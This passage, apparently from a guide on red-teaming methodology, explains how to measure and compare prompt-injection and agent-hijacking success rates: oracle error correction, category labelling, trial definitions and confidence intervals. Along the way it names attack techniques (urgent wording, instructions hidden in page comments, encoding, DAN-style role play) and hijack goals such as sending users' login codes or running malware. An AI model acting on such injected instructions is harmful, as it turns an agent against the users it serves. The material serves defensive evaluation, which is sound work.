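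Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much scores depend on the choice of oracle. They used Garak, an open-source scanner that sends hostile prompts to chat models and checks the responses, mostly with fixed rules such as searching for certain words. They ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category and three repeats, producing about 23,000 responses. They then had Grok-4.1 judge the same responses, so any difference in the scores came from the oracle.

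Garak's checks and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Across all 25, the disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97%. Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label every response in the 22 categories and used its labels as the reference. The table shows how often each oracle agreed with GPT-5.2's labels.

| Garak category | What the prompts attempt | Garak's own check | Grok-4.1 |
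|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Get the model to support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Obtain malicious software | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Derail the model with endless repetition | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | Draw it into controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| XSS | Produce web content that can leak data | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| DAN | Make it play a character without rules | 65.7% | 92.3% |
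| Phrasing | Reword a harmful request, such as in the past tense | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Encoding | Hide an instruction in a code | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Do Not Answer | Get answers to questions it should decline | 74.3% | 97.3% |
| Grandma | Use an emotional story about a grandmother | 75.5% | 96.1% |
| LMRC | Elicit various kinds of offensive or harmful text | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Prompt Inject | Override the task it was given | 79.7% | 91.0% |
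| TAP | Use prompts from Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Goodside | Use tricks publicised by the researcher Riley Goodside | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Glitch | Confuse it with unusual tokens | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Leak Replay | Make it reproduce training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| ANSI Escape | Produce codes that control a terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Latent Injection | Hide an instruction in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
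| Package Hallucination | Get code that uses nonexistent packages | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Suffix | Add machine-generated text to a harmful request | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| Snowball | Elicit false answers to very hard questions | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Produce text that security scanners flag | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Average | | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Grok-4.1 was more accurate on average, but Garak's own checks did better in four categories. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88.1% accurate, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone. The 2% for Misleading is far worse than guessing, which suggests that Garak's check and GPT-5.2 applied different definitions of success. Both oracles did badly on Topic, and Erez and colleagues suggest that the definition may be ambiguous in such cases.

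GPT-5.2's reference labels contain errors too. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted ten responses as successes and missed four actual successes. Four of the ten were in Encoding, although the sample averaged only eight responses per category. The accuracy figures for Encoding may therefore reflect errors by GPT-5.2 as much as errors by the other oracles.

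Erez and colleagues also give each success rate an uncertainty range, based on how often Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. With 10% disagreement, a success rate of 40% would have a range of 30% to 50%. The widest ranges extended 33 percentage points either way. Erez and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty depends mainly on the type of attack, because the ranges were similarly wide for all three target models.

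The range is a worst case because it assumes that all the errors go in the same direction. If the disagreement rates were averages over the three models, the widths would match automatically, and the similarity between models would be weaker evidence than it looks. The wide variation between categories doesn't depend on this calculation, and it is a good reason not to assume that a judge checked on one technique works equally well on another.

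Garak tests chat responses rather than agents' actions, and a final-state check avoids many of these problems. But relying on a judge is still risky. Grok-4.1 misjudged about 9% of responses in each of the two categories closest to agent hijacking, Prompt Inject and Latent Injection. If the true hijack rate were 5%, a judge with that error rate would make more mistakes than there were hijacks.

### Correcting a score for the oracle's errors

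Overall accuracy is not enough to correct a score, because missed hijacks lower it and false alarms raise it. The correction needs two rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real hijacks that the oracle counts.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other tests that it wrongly counts as hijacks.

The oracle counts a fraction TPR of the real hijacks and a fraction FPR of everything else, so:

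observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Suppose two techniques both have a measured attack success rate of 10%, and the oracle detects 90% of real hijacks for each, but its false positive rate is 5% for one and 1% for the other.

- FPR of 5%: (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 5.9%
- FPR of 1%: (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 10.1%

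The two techniques have identical scores, but the true success rate of one is 42% lower than that of the other. In 1,000 tests of the weaker technique, 59 would be real hijacks, and the oracle would count 53 of them. It would also wrongly count 47 of the other 941 tests, for a total of 100 recorded hijacks. Nearly half of these would be false, even though the oracle would be right in about 95% of the tests. If the oracle's error rates differ between two techniques, their ranking can also be reversed.

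False positives matter most when hijacks are rare, because the oracle then has more chances to flag a test wrongly. In the invented campaign from the first section, encoded text had a measured success rate of 3.3%. With an FPR of 5%, the formula gives a true rate of minus 2%, so the recorded hijacks could all be false alarms.

The correction also depends on how well the tester knows the error rates. If the oracle wrongly counted two of 40 harmless runs as hijacks, its estimated FPR is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample) runs from 0.6% to 17%. A technique with a score of 10% could then have a true success rate anywhere from zero to 10.5%. With 20 false alarms in 400 harmless runs, the estimated FPR is still 5%, but the range for the true success rate narrows to about 3% to 8%. These ranges treat the TPR as known, so the full uncertainty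 is larger.

The error rates must also come from the same category and campaign as the results they are used to correct. A fuzzer keeps the payloads that its oracle counts as successes, including false positives. If the oracle guides the search, false positives can become more common as the campaign goes on, so an FPR measured on the initial seeds may be too low. Runs without a payload can also underestimate the FPR, because they reveal accidental false positives but not the mistakes a judge makes when an agent discusses an attack.

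### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct way to estimate the errors is to read a random sample of recorded hijacks and a random sample of recorded failures in every category. The tester can then calculate:

corrected score = (confirmed hijacks + estimated missed hijacks) ÷ tests

The table applies this to the invented campaign. The tester reads all 63 recorded hijacks and 180 of the 337 failures.

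| Technique | Hijacks confirmed | Missed hijacks found | Original score | Corrected score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 38 of 44 | 1 in 50 failures | 20.0% | 18.9% | 92% | 3.4% |
| Instructions in page comments | 5 of 9 | 0 in 50 failures | 10.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Instructions split across a page | 9 of 9 | 2 in 51 failures | 15.0% | 18.3% | 82% | 0% |
| Encoded text | 1 of 1 | 0 in 29 failures | 3.3% | 3.3% | 100% | 0% |

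For urgent wording, the tester checked 50 of the 176 failures and found one missed hijack, which suggests about 3.5 among all 176. Adding the 38 confirmed hijacks gives 41.5 in 220 tests, or 18.9%. Urgent wording and split instructions now have almost the same score, while the score for page comments has dropped by nearly half.

The oracle's miss rate is the share of all hijacks that it marks as failures. For urgent wording, it missed about 8% of hijacks (3.5 of 41.5), even though only 2% of the attempts it marked as failures were hijacks.

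Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the failures nobody has read. Finding one missed hijack in a sample of 50 means there could be anywhere from almost none to about 19 among the 176 failures, which would put the score for urgent wording between 17% and 26%. Extra reading should therefore go to categories with many unread failures. The 100% TPR for encoded text means very little because it is based on a single hijack.

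Reviewers need a written definition of success for each goal, and they should label each transcript before seeing the oracle's label. A second reviewer should label some of the same transcripts. If the two often disagree about a category, the tester should clarify the definition and label those tests again before publishing a score. The published table should give the TPR and FPR for each category, with the number of transcripts used to calculate them, because a campaign-wide average would hide the differences that distort the comparison.

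## Assigning tests to categories and computing the score

Once a tester knows which tests were hijacks, every test needs a second label for the kind of attack it used. This label determines the test's row in the table, and a different labelling rule can halve a category's score.

### What a category can name

In the invented campaign from the first section, the four categories describe different aspects of a payload: its phrasing, its hiding place, its arrangement on the page and the characters it uses. If an attacker encoded an urgent instruction and split it across several page comments, the payload would fit all four.

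Mixing labels like this makes the scores hard to compare. Urgent wording scored 20% and page comments 10%. But if the fuzzer put most of its urgent payloads in customer reviews and wrote most of its page comments in neutral language, the gap could come from the wording, the hiding place or both. The developer needs to know which because the fixes differ. Software can remove comments from a page before the model reads it, which would stop those payloads whatever their wording, but it can't remove every urgent sentence because genuine customers write those too.

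Published lists have the same problem. The Garak scanner discussed in the previous section has separate categories for encoded instructions (a form), obtaining malicious software (a goal) and instructions hidden in documents (a hiding place).

Some testers sort attacks only by what the attacker wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing published with the model, includes results from a benchmark with four such categories: breaching confidentiality, introducing competing objectives, generating prohibited content and carrying out prohibited actions, such as unauthorised payments. These categories help a developer judge how much damage an attack could do, but each category's score partly reflects how hard its goals are to achieve.

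Chouldechova and colleagues raise this problem with tests of chatbots, which often compare success rates for different types of harmful request. Evaluators have no principled way to match the difficulty of the requests, so those in one category may be harder than those in another. They argue that the comparison still makes sense if each category contains the harmful requests that users actually send. The rates then show which type gets a harmful answer more often in practice, though not why. A fuzzer's payloads aren't a sample of real attacks, so someone running a campaign can rarely rely on this argument.

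Labels can also name a product feature, such as coding or web browsing, which makes it easy to send each problem to the right team. But testers usually use different tasks and attacks for each feature, so a difference between two features' scores may have little to do with the features themselves.

### Payloads that combine techniques

Even when the categories are clearly distinct, a payload can fit more than one of them, because crossover during the search merges two seeds into one payload. Suppose 30 of the 90 page-comment payloads in the invented campaign also used urgent wording, and these 30 produced six of the nine hijacks. The tester could label these 30 payloads in four ways.

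| Treatment of the 30 mixed payloads | Urgent wording | Page comments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as page comments | 44 of 220 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | |
| Count as urgent wording | 50 of 250 (20%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | |
| Count under both labels | 50 of 250 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | |
| Give them their own category | 44 of 220 (20%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

The score for page comments is 10% or 5%, depending on the rule. The last row is the most informative because it shows that neutral instructions in page comments rarely worked, while urgent ones worked as well there as anywhere else. This suggests that the wording mattered more than the hiding place. Six hijacks are weak evidence for that, but the other rows don't show this pattern.

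If the tester allows several labels per test, the categories overlap. Here they would add up to 430 tests and 69 hijacks, although the campaign had only 400 tests and 63 hijacks. The overall rate therefore has to be calculated from the list of tests, not from the rows of the table.

Whatever the rule, the tester should write it down before the first test and apply it to the text of each payload. Copying a seed's label to its payloads is quicker but unreliable, because a model that rephrases an urgent message may leave out the urgency. The person or program assigning labels also shouldn't know which tests succeeded. Someone who reads only the 63 successful payloads might notice that a dozen mention a delivery problem and create a category for them. Unless they also search the 337 failures for that theme, the category will score 100%. Even after that search, the score will tend to be too high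 because the category was created because of its successes, so the tester should score it on new tests.

The cleanest remedy is to vary one factor at a time. The fuzzer in *PROMPTFUZZ* does this for its mutations before the main search. It applies each of five mutations to every seed and runs each resulting payload against the same defences. With 80 seeds and 50 defences, that makes 4,000 tests per mutation. The mutations' success rates are directly comparable because they all use the same seeds and defences. The fuzzer then uses those rates as weights to choose the more successful mutations more often in the main search, so results from that stage no longer compare the mutations evenly.

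A tester can treat techniques the same way. In this invented example, the fuzzer writes a neutral and an urgent version of each instruction, places each version in a review and in a page comment, and runs 100 tests of each combination on the same tasks.

| Hiding place | Neutral wording | Urgent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Customer review | 8% | 20% |
| Page comment | 5% | 6% |

Urgent wording has an average score of 13%, twice the average for neutral wording, but nearly all of the increase comes from reviews. A developer who saw only the averages might expect urgency to help an attacker everywhere.

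Grids like this grow quickly. Four wordings, four hiding places and five goals make 80 combinations, so a budget of 400 tests would allow only five tests of each. It is usually more practical to vary the one or two factors that would change what the developer does and keep the rest fixed.

### Share of hijacks and success rate

In the invented campaign, 20% of tests with urgent wording succeeded, against 15% of those with split instructions, so a test with urgent wording was a third more likely to succeed. Comparing each technique's share of the 63 hijacks exaggerates this difference, because urgent wording was used in more tests. It produced 44 hijacks (70%), about five times as many as the nine (14%) from split instructions.

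The two measures are linked by the number of tests:

share of hijacks = share of tests × category score ÷ overall rate

For urgent wording, this gives 55% × 20% ÷ 15.75% = 70%. If the fuzzer had run 100 tests of each technique and the scores had stayed the same, urgent wording would have produced about 41% of the hijacks.

A pie chart of successful attacks by technique partly reflects how many tests the fuzzer ran with each one. Each technique's share of the successes is still useful for planning how to read the transcripts, but its success rate is a better measure of how likely it is to work.

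A technique the fuzzer never tried has no success rate, so its score in the table should be blank. A zero would suggest that the agent had resisted the technique.

### Pooled and plain averages

There are two common ways to summarise the four categories in one number. The pooled rate divides all hijacks by all tests, which gives 63 ÷ 400 = 15.8%. The plain average gives every category the same weight:

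(20.0% + 10.0% + 15.0% + 3.3%) ÷ 4 = 12.1%

The pooled rate is higher because more than half of the tests used the most successful technique.

The plain average removes the effect of the allocation, but it depends on how the tester defines the categories. If the tester split urgent wording into "deadlines" and "warnings", each with a score of 20%, the plain average would rise to 13.7% with no change to the tests. It also gives small categories a lot of influence. One more hijack with encoded text, which had only 30 tests, would raise the average by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for one more with urgent wording.

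A developer who knows roughly which attacks the agent faces in use can weight the categories by how common each one is. If 60% of real attacks used page comments, 30% urgent wording and 5% each of the other two, the expected success rate would be 12.9%. For most products these weights are guesses, and attackers will change techniques once one stops working. Two campaigns should use the same weights if their totals will be compared.

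### What counts as a trial

The rates above count each test as a trial. Counting payloads or goals instead can change a success rate far more than the choice of average does. In another invented example, a fuzzer runs each of four payloads once against each of ten attack goals, for 40 tests.

| Payload | Goals reached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 40% |
| B | 1, 2 and 5 | 30% |
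| C | 6 | 10% |
| D | None | 0% |

The same 40 results support at least six different success rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that succeeded | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Payloads that worked at least once | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Goals reached by any payload | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Goals reached within two tests | Average over all pairs of tests | 37% |
| Goals reached by the best payload | 4 of 10 | 40% |
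| Goals reached by either of the best two | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Success within k tests is the share of goals reached at least once when each is tried k times. If a tester has run n tests on a goal and c of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of those tests includes a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two of the four tests on goal 1 succeeded. Only one of the six ways to choose two tests from four contains neither success, so the chance that a pair includes at least one success is 5/6. For a goal with one success, three of the six pairs exclude it, so the chance is 1/2. Goals 1 and 2 have two successes each, goals 3 to 6 have one each and the other four have none, so the average chance across the ten goals is 36.7%.

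This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Success per test suits an attacker who gets one chance, or a developer estimating how many of a thousand malicious emails would work. The share of payloads that ever worked is harder to use, because it rises whenever the fuzzer tries its payloads on more goals. (A tester can also require a payload to work several times, which lowers the rate instead of raising it.)

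Wang and colleagues used the union of the best payloads for AgentVigil. This is a kind of success within k tests in which the tester picks the payloads after seeing their results. Payloads A and B reach half of the goals here partly because the tester chose them for their results on those same ten goals, so they would probably do worse on new goals.

*PROMPTFUZZ* was an early paper to report several measures side by side. Its target was GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than an agent. Each trial was a defence, a pair of protective prompts placed before and after the attacker's text. There were 150 defences for each of two tasks. The table shows the results for one task, making the model output a forbidden phrase.

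| Source of the prompts | Best single prompt | Best five together | Any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 handwritten seeds | 18.0% | 38.7% | 80.0% |
| 5 handwritten prompts from another dataset | 19.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| PROMPTFUZZ | 75.3% | 86.0% | 98.5% |

On the other task, extracting a secret code, PROMPTFUZZ's three rates were 64.9%, 84.0% and 92.9%.

The five prompts from another dataset did slightly better than the 80 seeds in the first two columns, but in the last column they succeeded against barely half as many defences. With only five prompts, "best five" and "any" are the same thing, while the seeds had 75 more chances. The last column favours PROMPTFUZZ even more, because it could send the model up to 150,000 queries per task. Its lead in the first column is better evidence of a successful search, since that column counts only one prompt per method, although PROMPTFUZZ had far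 more to choose from.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. In their analogy, a medical trial can't show that a new drug is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part. To compare attack success rates, a reader similarly needs to know which goals the attacker pursued, under what conditions, and how many attempts counted towards a success.

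Their main example comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. Its developers took eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it was harmful. The other jailbreak, GCG, described in the second section, got one answer per request. The published success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

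With 392 attempts, even a very weak attack can look strong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The 89% and 31% therefore don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, by testing that many of the versions it produces during its 500 optimisation steps.

They also ran a new experiment to test whether the settings themselves mattered, taking 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it moved others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough to produce a success over 49 tries.

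This effect can be large. Consider two hypothetical agents, each with a 20% attack success rate per test. Two of ten attacks always work on the first agent and the other eight never do, so its attack success rate within 49 tests is still 20%. On the second agent, each of the ten attacks has a 20% chance of working in any test, so the rate within 49 tests is almost exactly 100%.

Repeating an unmodified request can also work almost as well as a strong jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, a report of a fuzzer's success within k tests should include the results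 of running the original seeds k times, to show how much the mutations added.

The same name can refer to different rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked in one paper, and the success rate of the single best template in another. In the example with four payloads, those rates would be 60% and 40%. They also found that many definitions were ambiguous and often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed records. A tester can avoid this problem by saving one line per test with the payload, its labels, the goal, the user task, the attempt number and the result. Every measure in this section can be computed from such a log.

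### CAISI's hijacking experiments

In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, the success rate against the same model varied widely with the payloads, the goals and the number of tries. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates themselves are out of date.

CAISI began with AgentDojo's own attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed these on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and measured them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so 11% would have been a serious underestimate of the risk. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments.

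CAISI also added new attack goals and looked at five goals separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and the sent message, and demanding a ransom

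The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between goals. The malicious program had a high success rate and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. File theft succeeded much less often but would do serious damage. The average gives both the same weight as a harmless email.

The rise to 80% after 25 attempts, mentioned in the first section, is surprisingly small. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, fewer than one in a billion would fail all 25 times (0.43²⁵), and the success rate would be almost exactly 100%. The attacks' chances of success must therefore have varied a great deal, with some failing nearly every time.

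The two averages, 57% after one try and 80% after 25, could come from different patterns of failure. The agent may never have carried out one of the five goals and carried out the other four 71% of the time. Or every goal may have been impossible in a fifth of the scenarios and had a 71% chance in the rest. In the first case the developer could stop worrying about one goal, at least against these payloads, while in the second all five would need attention. Publishing the number of successes for each combination of goal and user task would show where the failures were.

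### Rates in developers' system cards

Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates by surface (the kind of environment the agent works in) and by number of attempts. The table combines figures from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. All the figures are for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards against prompt injection.

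| Model and surface | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14.3%) |
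| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 (9.1%) |

In computer use, where the agent operates a graphical desktop, Fable 5.1 was hijacked twice. That is a rate of 0.07% across 2,800 attempts but 14.3% across 14 scenarios, so either figure alone would give a poor idea of the result.

Anthropic labels the 17.8% for Opus 4.6 as the rate for one attempt, but it is probably an average over many. The other computer-use percentages fit a set of 14 scenarios (11 of 14 is 78.6%), and one attempt at each can't produce 17.8%. If the attacker refines its payloads as it goes, the average would include later, better attempts and overstate the chance of a first attempt succeeding.

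The last column also mixes results from 200 attempts per scenario with results from ten. Fable 5.1's attack success rate is much higher for coding than for browsing, but the attacker had 20 times as many attempts at each coding scenario. The published totals allow a rough correction. About 740 of the 8,000 coding attempts succeeded, spread over 31 of the 40 scenarios. If the successes were divided equally among those 31, ten attempts chosen at random from each scenario would have succeeded at least once in about 56% of the 40. If a few scenarios accounted for nearly all the successes, the figure could be as low as 13%. Both figures are above the browser's 9.1%, so coding did have the higher rate, though the margin is uncertain and the attacks were entirely different.

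The tests changed between February and September, as well as the models, so the table isn't good evidence that Anthropic's models got worse at resisting attacks in coding and browsing and far better in computer use. For Opus 4.6, the browser test had 389 scenarios, and Anthropic counted only the injections that the model had viewed. For Fable 5.1, the test had 110 scenarios, chosen so that the model always encountered the attack, and the attacks came from earlier testing against Opus 4.7.

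The Fable 5.1 results also include answers from other models. When a classifier flags a request as possibly related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the first coding test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, including all those that led to successful attacks. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests and again accounted for every success, so roughly 89% of the attacks it faced worked.

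The combined rate is the relevant one for a customer, who gets whichever model answers. It is a much weaker measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance to attacks. The zero for direct answers isn't conclusive either, because the classifier decides which requests reach Fable 5.1, and those it passes to the older model may include the more effective attacks.

The stronger attacker also changed which of two models was more vulnerable. In the first coding test, attacks succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. In the second, the rates rose to 90.93% for Opus 5 and 56.87% for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had trained the new attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact scenario or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Safeguards that inspect tool results for injections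 lowered the success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Even the ranking of surfaces depends on the attacks, so a developer with only one set of results might secure the wrong surface first. Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions because they worked on several models. The overall success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% in computer use and 0.3% in coding, whereas coding had the higher rate in the tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker.

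Comparisons between models are safer within one system card, where the models usually face the same test. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the topics of his review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That section is the best starting point for assessing an agent built on the newer model, but the scenarios, attackers and number of attempts need checking before its rates are compared with those for Fable 5.1.

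## How many tests each category needs

A category score comes from a limited number of tests, and a second campaign with the same payloads and agent would give a slightly different score. How much a score varies by chance depends mainly on the number of tests, and a tester can estimate this variation before the campaign starts.

The calculations below assume that the tests in a category are independent and all have the same chance of success. This is rarely true in fuzzing campaigns, because many tests share a payload or a task, so the numbers of tests given here are best treated as minimums. The calculations also assume that the oracle's labels are correct.

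### A range instead of a single score

The usual way to show the effect of luck is a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in 95 of every 100 repeated campaigns, where the true rate is the one an unlimited number of tests would give. The textbook formula is:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ tests)

For urgent wording, the formula gives 20% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points, which is reasonable. For encoded text, with one hijack in 30 tests, it gives a range from −3% to 10%, although a success rate can't be negative. If encoded text had produced no hijacks, the formula would have given 0% with no margin of error, even though 30 tests can't establish that the true rate is zero.

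Running more tests doesn't reliably make the textbook interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, a supposedly 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 tests, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from campaigns with exactly one success. Their upper limit is just under 3 divided by the number of tests, which falls below 0.5% at 592 tests, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

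The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations of language models with known true rates. With 100 questions per evaluation, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

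The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. It works out the likely spread of results separately for each candidate rate, while the textbook formula uses only the spread implied by the observed score. With p for the score, n for the number of tests and z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For encoded text, this comes to 8.6% plus or minus 8.0 points, or about 1% to 17%. The middle of the range is well above the observed 3.3%, which is sensible because a technique with a true rate of 10% would produce one hijack or none in 30 tests about 18% of the time.

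| Technique | Hijacks | Score | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 44 of 220 | 20.0% | 15% to 25% | 15% to 26% |
| Instructions in page comments | 9 of 90 | 10.0% | 4% to 16% | 5% to 18% |
| Instructions split across a page | 9 of 60 | 15.0% | 6% to 24% | 8% to 26% |
| Encoded text | 1 of 30 | 3.3% | −3% to 10% | 1% to 17% |

As a shortcut for samples above 40, Brown and colleagues suggest adding two successes and two failures and then using the textbook formula. For page comments, this gives 11 hijacks in 94 tests, and the interval is again 5% to 18%.

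*Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, gives a Wilson confidence interval for every success rate in its main tables. One handwritten template succeeded on 23.6% of 949 AgentDojo task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an interval from 21.0% to 26.4%. That interval is more than five points wide, and halving it would take about four times as many trials.

### When no test succeeds

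A score of 0% needs an upper limit more than any other score does. If the true rate is p, the chance that n tests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a category has no hijacks in 8 tests, the upper limit on its hijack rate is 31%. With no hijacks in 200 tests, the limit falls to 1.5%. A table would show both categories as 0%, although the first could easily be the agent's worst weakness. When there are no hijacks in more than about 30 tests, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

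The same formula gives the number of clean tests to plan for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts that number at 299 to rule out a true rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no successful attacks, favours one success rate over another. With 520 tests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A developer would therefore need far more than 520 clean tests to show that they had halved the rate of a rare failure.

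Published limits can differ slightly because some are one-sided and others two-sided. Two of the templates in *Learning to Inject* never succeeded in 144 trials on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two-sided Wilson interval has an upper limit of 2.6%. The one-sided limit for the same result is 2.1%.

### Comparing two categories

The Wilson intervals for urgent wording and page comments overlap between 15% and 18%, but the two techniques may still be distinguishable, because the true rates would meet in that range only if bad luck had affected both categories at once. The better check is an interval for the difference between the two scores, which can be calculated from the two Wilson intervals using a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe. If that interval excludes zero, the difference is larger than luck would usually produce.

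Urgent wording scored 10 points higher than page comments (interval 0.8 to 17.4) and 16.7 points higher than encoded text (interval 2.5 to 23.1). Both intervals exclude zero, the first only narrowly. The intervals for the other four pairs all include zero. For example, the interval for urgent wording against split instructions runs from −7 to 14 points.

That last result doesn't mean the two techniques are equally effective. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian calculation that gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other, starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely. It gives a roughly 80% chance that urgent wording is the more effective technique. A developer who has to fix one weakness first could reasonably act on those odds, but shouldn't publish them as a ranking.

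Very small samples can make a difference look meaningful when it isn't. All ten add-ons that Zhang and colleagues rewrote with VeriGrey worked on Kimi-K2.5 and nine worked on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives Wilson intervals of 72% to 100% and 60% to 98%. If the two models were equally vulnerable, the single failure would have been equally likely to occur on either.

To plan a comparison, the tester picks two rates that it would be useful to tell apart and calculates the number of tests per category:

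n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 tests of each technique. The last column of the table shows how many tests it takes to compare 12 categories with each other.

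| True rates | Tests per category, one comparison | Tests per category, 66 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 | 200 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 440 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 970 |
| 15% and 20% | 900 | 2,040 |

The bottom row compares split instructions with urgent wording, assuming their measured success rates are their true rates. This comparison needs 900 tests of each technique, but the invented campaign ran 60 tests of split instructions and 220 of urgent wording.

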